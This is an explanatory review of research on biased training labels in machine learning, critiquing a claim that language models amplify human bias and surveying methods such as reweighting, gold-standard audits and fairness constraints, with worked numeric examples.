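*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models amplify human bias and that many of their biases are getting worse with each generation. It says that studies typically find larger effects in models' outputs than in the training data or the people who produced it, and cites five studies on dialect prejudice, judgments based on faces, cognitive dissonance, moral decisions and image generation.

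None of the five studies examines annotators' labels. A model can also be more biased than a sample of human participants even if training didn't amplify the bias, because those participants may be less biased than the people whose text and ratings the model learned from.

In the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues, several widely used models, given the same content in both dialects, were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs and to convict them of crimes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the stereotypes behind these judgments as more negative than anything people today willingly say. But this compares the models' hidden bias with the opinions people admit to, and people's hidden biases may be worse than what they admit.

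The commentary also cites the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, but that experiment tested how a biased model influences people, not how a model becomes biased. Lehr, one of the commentary's three authors, owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

Researchers could test the claim for rated data by measuring the annotators and the trained model on the same cases, as Glickman and Sharot did with faces. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask AI companies to give outside researchers access to models saved at successive stages of training. With that access, researchers could also measure how much bias the model had after pretraining and how much the ratings added or removed.

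## Tests of methods that detect and correct biased labels

Some methods estimate how biased a set of labels is, and others train a fairer model from biased labels. In tests where researchers deliberately added bias to the labels, several methods undid much of its effect. But each requires information that the biased labels don't contain, such as a few hundred gold-standard labels or a correct assumption about how the bias arose.

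### Why biased labels can't reveal their own bias

Suppose ten annotators score the same essays, and all of them take half a point off when the student's name looks foreign. Comparing the annotators with each other would reveal nothing, because they agree. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write an annotator's label for an item as the sum of four parts:

label = μ + β + ρ + σ

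Here μ is the item's true value, β is error caused by the item itself (such as an ambiguous text), ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ is the error of the moment. If several people label each item more than once, researchers can estimate how large σ is and how much ρ differs between people. But they can estimate only the sum of μ and β, because every label of an item includes the same μ and β. A penalty that every annotator applies to the same essays is part of β, so an essay worth 7 with a penalty of 0.5 gets the same scores as an essay worth 6.5.

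Comparing the groups' approval rates doesn't solve the problem either, since the groups may really differ and equal rates can hide bad decisions, as in the earlier lending example. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) gives the example of the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. A team can comply by interviewing weak candidates it doesn't intend to hire.

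Papers on fairness often acknowledge that labels may be biased, but Bakalar and colleagues noted in 2021 that few of them measure the bias.

### Estimating bias from a few gold-standard labels

Dong and colleagues propose a way to measure the bias of people whose decisions nobody has checked. It needs a small set of gold-standard labels, for instance from a panel of senior recruiters with plenty of time. The panel doesn't have to judge the same cases as the recruiters under test. The method relies on inheritance: if a model learns a recruiter's bias along with the recruiter's other habits, it can take the recruiter's place on the panel's cases. For recruiters who judge men and women, the steps are:

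1. Train a separate model to predict each recruiter's decisions.
2. Correct for any bias that training added or removed. To do this, adjust each model's cutoffs for men and women until the number it approves in each group is the same multiple, *c*, of the number the recruiter approved.
3. Run the adjusted models on the panel's cases.
4. For each model, subtract the share of qualified women it approves from the share of qualified men it approves, counting as qualified everyone the panel approved. Divide the result by *c*.

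Suppose a recruiter approved 300 men and 200 women, and *c* is 0.9. The adjusted model must then approve 270 of the men and 180 of the women in the recruiter's files. If it approves 81% of the panel's qualified men and 54% of the panel's qualified women, the gap is 27 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9 gives an estimated bias of 30 points.

Dong and colleagues prove that this estimate is accurate if the model has the right mathematical form for the recruiter's decisions, the panel's cases come from the same population as the recruiter's, and the panel's judgments are correct.

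The researchers tested the method on real records about income, credit card defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions, but simulated all the decisions and gold-standard labels. In each dataset, ten simulated decision-makers approved about 95% of the qualified men but only 50% to 90% of the qualified women. In some simulations the decision-makers held women to a higher standard, and in others they misjudged a particular trait in women, so they also ranked women wrongly. The researchers deliberately simulated the labels with a different kind of model from the one the method fits, so the proof's main assumption didn't hold.

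The table shows how far the estimates were from the true bias, in percentage points, averaged over the 16 combinations of dataset, type of bias and share of qualified people.

| Method | 100 gold-standard labels per group | 400 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' method | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Model trained only on gold-standard labels | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Difference in approval rates | 17.4 | 17.5 |
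| Confident learning | 22.6 | 22.6 |

Confident learning, a popular method for finding wrong labels, trains a model on the data and flags labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions. In the simulations with a higher standard for women, where the true gap averaged about 23 points, it did about as badly as reporting no bias at all. The method assumes that errors are random among cases with the same correct answer, which rules out errors that depend on the group.

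The difference in approval rates was also bound to do badly because it measures something other than the gap among qualified people. If only 20% of people are qualified, a 30-point gap among them changes the difference in overall approval rates by only about 6 points. The comparison therefore makes the new method look better than it should.

With an average error of 5 points, the method can identify a recruiter who overlooks 40% of qualified women, but it can't distinguish a 5-point bias from none. The simulated recruiters also based their decisions only on recorded information. A real recruiter may react to a candidate's voice or manner, and a model can't imitate that reaction if the records don't describe what prompted it.

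### Audits that weaken as the bias grows

Without gold-standard labels, an audit can only look for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapted confident learning to models that outline objects in images. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines in a growing share of the women's pictures. They then trained models on some of the images and, in the rest, counted the pixels where a model's confident prediction differed from the label.

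Suspected errors made up 3.1% of the outlined area in the women's pictures when no outlines were altered, 9.3% when a quarter of the women's outlines were too small, and 15.0% when half were. The figure stayed near 3% in the men's pictures. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small rather than too large.

When the researchers shrank all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened. The ratio of suspected errors in women's pictures to those in men's fell, and the measure of direction moved closer to zero, from −6.1% to −2.9%. The models had learned to draw women's outlines too small, so their outlines differed less from the labels. This kind of audit can therefore understate the bias when it is most severe.

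The usual score for these models was even more misleading. It is the area shared by the model's outline and the label, divided by the total area the two cover. When half of the labels for women were drawn too small, the gap between men and women was 11.4 points measured against the biased labels and 5.5 against the correct ones. When three-quarters were too small, the gap fell to 10.0 against the biased labels but rose to 17.0 against the correct ones, so the model would have seemed to be getting fairer to anyone who had only the biased labels.

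A large difference in suspected errors between groups doesn't prove that the labels are biased. In a collection of skin images, before the researchers altered any labels, the audit flagged possible errors in 27.2% of the outlined area for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. The annotators may have been less accurate on darker skin, or those images may have been harder for the models.

### Reweighting the training examples

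If developers know what form the bias takes, they may be able to undo it without finding the individual wrong labels. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum assume that labelers try to be accurate but have a certain amount of bias. Under this assumption, the observed labels are as close to the true ones as labels with that much bias can be.

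To state this precisely, let y_true(y|x) be the true probability that a person with features x has label y, and y_bias(y|x) the probability in the observed data. The amount of bias is the average of a function c(x, y) that expresses a fairness condition. For equal approval rates, c can be chosen so that its average is a group's approval rate minus the overall rate. Jiang and Nachum assume that this average is zero for the true labels and some other number, ε, for the observed ones. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The observed labels therefore minimise the average of

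Σ y_bias(y|x) · log[y_bias(y|x) / y_true(y|x)]

over all people, subject to the average of Σ y_bias(y|x) · c(x, y) being ε. Both sums run over the possible labels.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to multiply the constraint by an unknown number λ, add it to the quantity being minimised, and set the derivative to zero. This gives

log[y_bias(y|x) / y_true(y|x)] + λ·c(x, y) + constant = 0,

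where the constant makes each person's probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging shows that y_bias is proportional to y_true · e^(−λc), so y_true is proportional to y_bias · e^(λc). Multiplying each example by the right exponential weight therefore cancels the bias.

In the training procedure, this means the bias changes the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. If it halves the odds for group B, a person with a true 60% chance of being qualified goes from odds of 1.5 (60 to 40) to 0.75, so reviewers mark only 43% of such people as qualified. Weighting B's positive examples by 2/3 and its negative examples by 1/3 undoes this, because the ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives is then (0.43 × 2/3) / (0.57 × 1/3), or 1.5 again.

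In practice nobody knows λ, so the procedure searches for it:

1. Set λ to zero, which gives every example the same weight, and train a model.
2. Measure the group's approval rate minus the overall rate.
3. Multiply this difference by a fixed step size and subtract the result from λ.
4. Give the group's positive examples a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its negative examples a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ).
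5. Train the model again, and repeat from step 2.

If the model approves 30% of group B and 40% of people overall, the difference is −0.1. With a step size of 1, λ rises from 0 to 0.1, and the weights become 0.525 for B's positive examples and 0.475 for its negative ones, so the next model will approve slightly more people from B.

Jiang and Nachum tested this procedure on five standard datasets, using four definitions of fairness, and compared it with two other fairness methods and ordinary training. It had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On census data used to predict high incomes, the violation of equal approval rates fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data used to predict which communities have high crime, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Since 30% of the communities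 counted as high-crime, a model that classified every community as low-crime would have had about the same error rate and no violation.

These tests used the datasets' own labels, which may be biased, so they can't show whether the new models were closer to the truth. Jiang and Nachum could check this in a test on images of handwritten digits, where they changed the label of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and tested the models on correct labels. Ordinary training gave 88.2% accuracy, reweighting gave 96.2%, and training on the correct labels gave 97.9%, so reweighting recovered about five-sixths of the lost accuracy. But the researchers gave the procedure the correct frequency of "2", and the wrong labels favoured one answer rather than a group of people.

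The fairness condition is the most important assumption. If qualified people are less common in one group, a procedure that aims for equal approval rates will treat this real difference as bias and train the model to ignore it. The correction also assumes a single factor for the whole group, which would be wrong if reviewers penalised only some of its members. A good result on old data may not hold in live use. When Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model, the bias reversed in the live pilot.

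### Requiring equal true-positive rates

The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people a model approves. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that requiring equal true-positive rates in two groups can make a model more accurate, even when nobody can check the rates against correct labels.

In their model of label bias, each truly qualified person in group B has a fixed probability, ν, of being labelled unqualified. The labels in group A are correct. The groups have equal shares of qualified people, and the best possible rule makes errors at the same rate, η, in both.

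Suppose group A has 700 applicants and group B has 300. Half of each group look promising on paper. Of the promising applicants, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of the others, so the best rule is to approve the promising ones. Reviewers wrongly labelled half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

| Applicants in B | Number | Truly qualified | Labelled qualified | Labelled unqualified |
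|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 150 | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| Others | 150 | 30 | 15 | 135 |

Most of the promising applicants in B now have negative labels. A model trained only to match the labels will reject everyone in B, because doing so contradicts 75 labels, while approving the promising applicants would contradict 105. The biased labeling halved the number of B applicants marked as qualified, and training amplified the bias by reducing the number approved to zero.

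Suppose the model must now approve the same share of those labelled qualified in each group. The best rule meets this requirement because it approves 280 of the 350 in A and 60 of the 75 in B, which is 80% of each. Rejecting everyone in B would mean rejecting everyone in A too, which would disagree with 425 labels in total. The best rule disagrees with 245, so the training program chooses it.

In general, the requirement prevents the model from rejecting everyone if

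(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is B's share of the applicants. The first part is what the model would lose by rejecting everyone in A, and the second is the effect of the labels in B. In the example, the total is 0.42 − 0.06, or 0.36. If B made up more than three-quarters of the applicants, the total would be negative and the model would reject everybody. When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the requirement recovers the best rule for any ν below 1.

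This works because the reviewers' mistakes are random among B's qualified applicants, so the 75 who kept their positive labels are a fair sample of all 150. If the reviewers had instead mislabelled 75 promising applicants and none of the others, the best rule would approve only 45 of the 75 people labelled qualified, or 60%, and would violate the requirement.

Adding a second requirement, equal false-positive rates, also rules out the best rule. In A, that rule approves 70 of the 350 people labelled unqualified, or 20%. In B, it approves 90 of 225, or 40%, although most of those 90 are actually qualified.

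Requiring equal approval rates would work in this example, since the best rule approves half of each group. Blum and Stangl still consider that requirement inadequate, because it fails when qualified people in B are missing from the data instead of mislabelled. The best rule would then approve a smaller share of the remaining B applicants.

Reweighting would also work here. Group A has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, while B has 75 positive and 225 negative. Counting each positive label in B three times makes the numbers equal and gives the promising applicants 180 positive labels against 90 negative ones. But reweighting can fail when two kinds of bias cancel out in the totals. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which a quarter of each group is qualified and the features identify those people perfectly. Suppose B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people, but two-thirds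 of the unqualified ones never enter the data and reviewers mislabel half of the qualified ones. The data then show 30 people labelled qualified out of 120, which is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. One more mislabelled qualified person would make an ordinary model reject all the qualified people in B. Requiring equal true-positive rates can still recover the best rule.

### A satisfied requirement is not a full repair

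Blum and Stangl's example has only two kinds of applicant, and the best cutoff lies between them. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied scores that rise gradually, where the cutoff can move. They asked whether a model that meets a fairness requirement on biased training data still meets it on correct data.

| Error in the training data | Equal approval rates | Equal true-positive rates | Equal false-positive rates |
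|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | still met | still met | violated |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | still met | usually violated | still met |

The results depend on which people each requirement covers. If reviewers mislabel some of B's qualified people at random, those still labelled "qualified" are typical of qualified people, so their approval rate is correct. The mislabelled people are counted as unqualified, which distorts the false-positive rate. If the labels are correct but the disadvantaged group's scores are too low, none of the three requirements generally works.

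A model may meet a fairness requirement and still be far from the best one. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and people's true chances of repaying a loan are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in both. A lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it should approve everyone above 50%. Biased records make everyone in B look half as likely to repay as they really are, so a lender with no fairness requirement would approve nobody in B. A lender required to equalize approval rates or true-positive rates would set the same cutoff for both groups, but at 67%. Because of the bias against B, it would also reject people in A whose chances are between 50% and 67%. Across both groups, it would approve only 56% of the people who would repay, compared with 75% at the correct cutoff of 50%.

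Liao and Naghizadeh found the same pattern in American credit scores when they lowered the apparent repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a fairness requirement, the most profitable rule excluded Black borrowers entirely, even at fairly low levels of bias. Fairness requirements prevented this, but the cutoffs rose for both Black and white borrowers.

They also flipped labels in two other datasets and tested the models on the original labels. Models with fairness requirements were sometimes more accurate than models without them, because the requirements kept the models from fitting the false labels too closely. In one of the datasets, true-positive rates stayed equal despite label errors that should have made them unequal, partly because the rates were already close to 100% and had little room to change.

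### When a repair looks like lost accuracy

Most developers would test a corrected model on held-out data with the same bias as the training data. The table shows the result of this test for the 1,000 applicants in Blum and Stangl's model.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy on biased labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 350 | 0 | 78.5% | 71% |
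| Equal true-positive rates | 350 | 150 | 75.5% | 80% |

The requirement raises the model's real accuracy by 9 points, but a developer who had only the biased labels would measure a 3-point drop. The higher error rates that Jiang and Nachum reported on the census data could likewise result from a successful correction or from a real loss of accuracy.

Few datasets about people contain both biased labels and accurate ones. Lenders and Calders (2023) made one for *Real-Life Performance of Fairness Interventions*. They started with records of high school students that included whether each student had passed an exam. They then asked people to estimate from descriptions of the students how well each had done, which produced a second, biased set of labels. Some fairness methods that looked good in the usual tests did not predict the real exam results well.

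This kind of dataset is more realistic than one with randomly flipped labels, because its mistakes come from people. But participants who read short descriptions in an experiment may make different mistakes from teachers who know their students.

### Collecting more of the same labels

When a model treats groups differently, people often collect more data. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tested what happens if the new labels have the same bias as the old ones. The study used active learning, in which a program chooses which cases people should label next. Some of the programs were designed to improve fairness, for example by seeking more labels for whichever group the model served worse.

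Their first test used census records, in which about a third of the men but only a tenth of the women had high incomes. The researchers imagined that an employer wanted to know what people deserved to earn. To create "correct" labels, they changed the labels of randomly chosen low-income women to positive until the share of positive labels was the same for women as for men. The programs were given only the recorded incomes. They started with ten people and added up to 200 more, one at a time.

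As a program designed for fairness collected more labels, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded incomes but grew when measured against the correct labels. The program had also misidentified the disadvantaged group. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is right about 90% of the time on the recorded labels, so men seem to be the group that needs help, but on the correct labels it is right about only two-thirds of the women. Some of the true gap was probably unavoidable, because the researchers had changed the women's labels at random and no model could have learned which ones.

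The second test used real human labels for 1,471 tweets. About ten crowd workers had judged whether each tweet was offensive, and an earlier project had supplied a gold-standard label. To create a worst case, Li and colleagues kept only the label for each tweet from the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other tweets. With more of these labels, the measured gap in accuracy between the dialects approached zero while the true gap widened. The gold standard could still contain some of the same bias because it was itself a majority vote of crowd workers, although they had instructions to consider context rather than react to particular words.

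All five ways of choosing cases, including random selection, showed a similar pattern. Seeking out people about whom the data contain little information, as the exploring algorithm did in hiring, therefore helps only if the new labels are better than the old ones.

### Borrowing labels from a trusted group

If developers believe one group's labels are sound, they can use them to correct the other group's. Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, train a model only on the favoured group and apply it to the disadvantaged group. Wherever the model predicts "qualified" and the label is "unqualified", they change the label. An optional second stage does the reverse, to remove undeserved positive labels from the favoured group.

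Sengamedu and Pham report that their method's corrections on artificial data were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups. Their method also changed slightly more labels that had been correct. On real data, they could check only whether the groups' approval rates became more equal. Giving positive labels to randomly chosen people in the disadvantaged group would also make those rates more equal.

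The method assumes that the same features indicate a qualified person in both groups. Blum and Stangl allow the best rule to differ between groups. They point out that if the same rule is best for both, a developer can avoid the biased labels by training only on group A.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* makes a weaker assumption. Its model learns how each group's outlines are drawn, as well as what the images have in common, and then draws every new outline in the style of the trusted group. When half of the women's training outlines were too small, the method reduced the true gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.5. When all of them were too small, it reduced the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. Standard fairness requirements and methods designed for noisy labels barely changed the gap in the face images. However, the method requires knowing which group's labels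 to trust. If annotators drew both groups' outlines badly, the model would reproduce their errors.

### Replacing the label

Sometimes a different label is available that doesn't depend on the biased judgment. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) used such a label for knee arthritis in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*. Black patients reported more pain than white patients, even when radiologists graded the damage in their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might have come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the radiologists missed.

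A model trained to predict radiologists' grades would repeat their omissions, so Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. Black patients reported more pain on average. Comparing patients with equal grades reduced this racial gap by 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while comparing patients with equal network predictions reduced it by 43%. Results were similar for the gaps in pain by income and education.

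This suggests that much of the unexplained pain came from physical damage that the grading system didn't capture. But the percentages alone don't rule out that the network partly recognised patients' race from their X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients.

Pierson and colleagues found that the network's ability to explain the gap also depended on having patients of different races and economic backgrounds in the training set. Reported pain can be biased too, if people in one group describe the same pain as milder than people in another group do. A network trained on those reports would underestimate the first group's pain.
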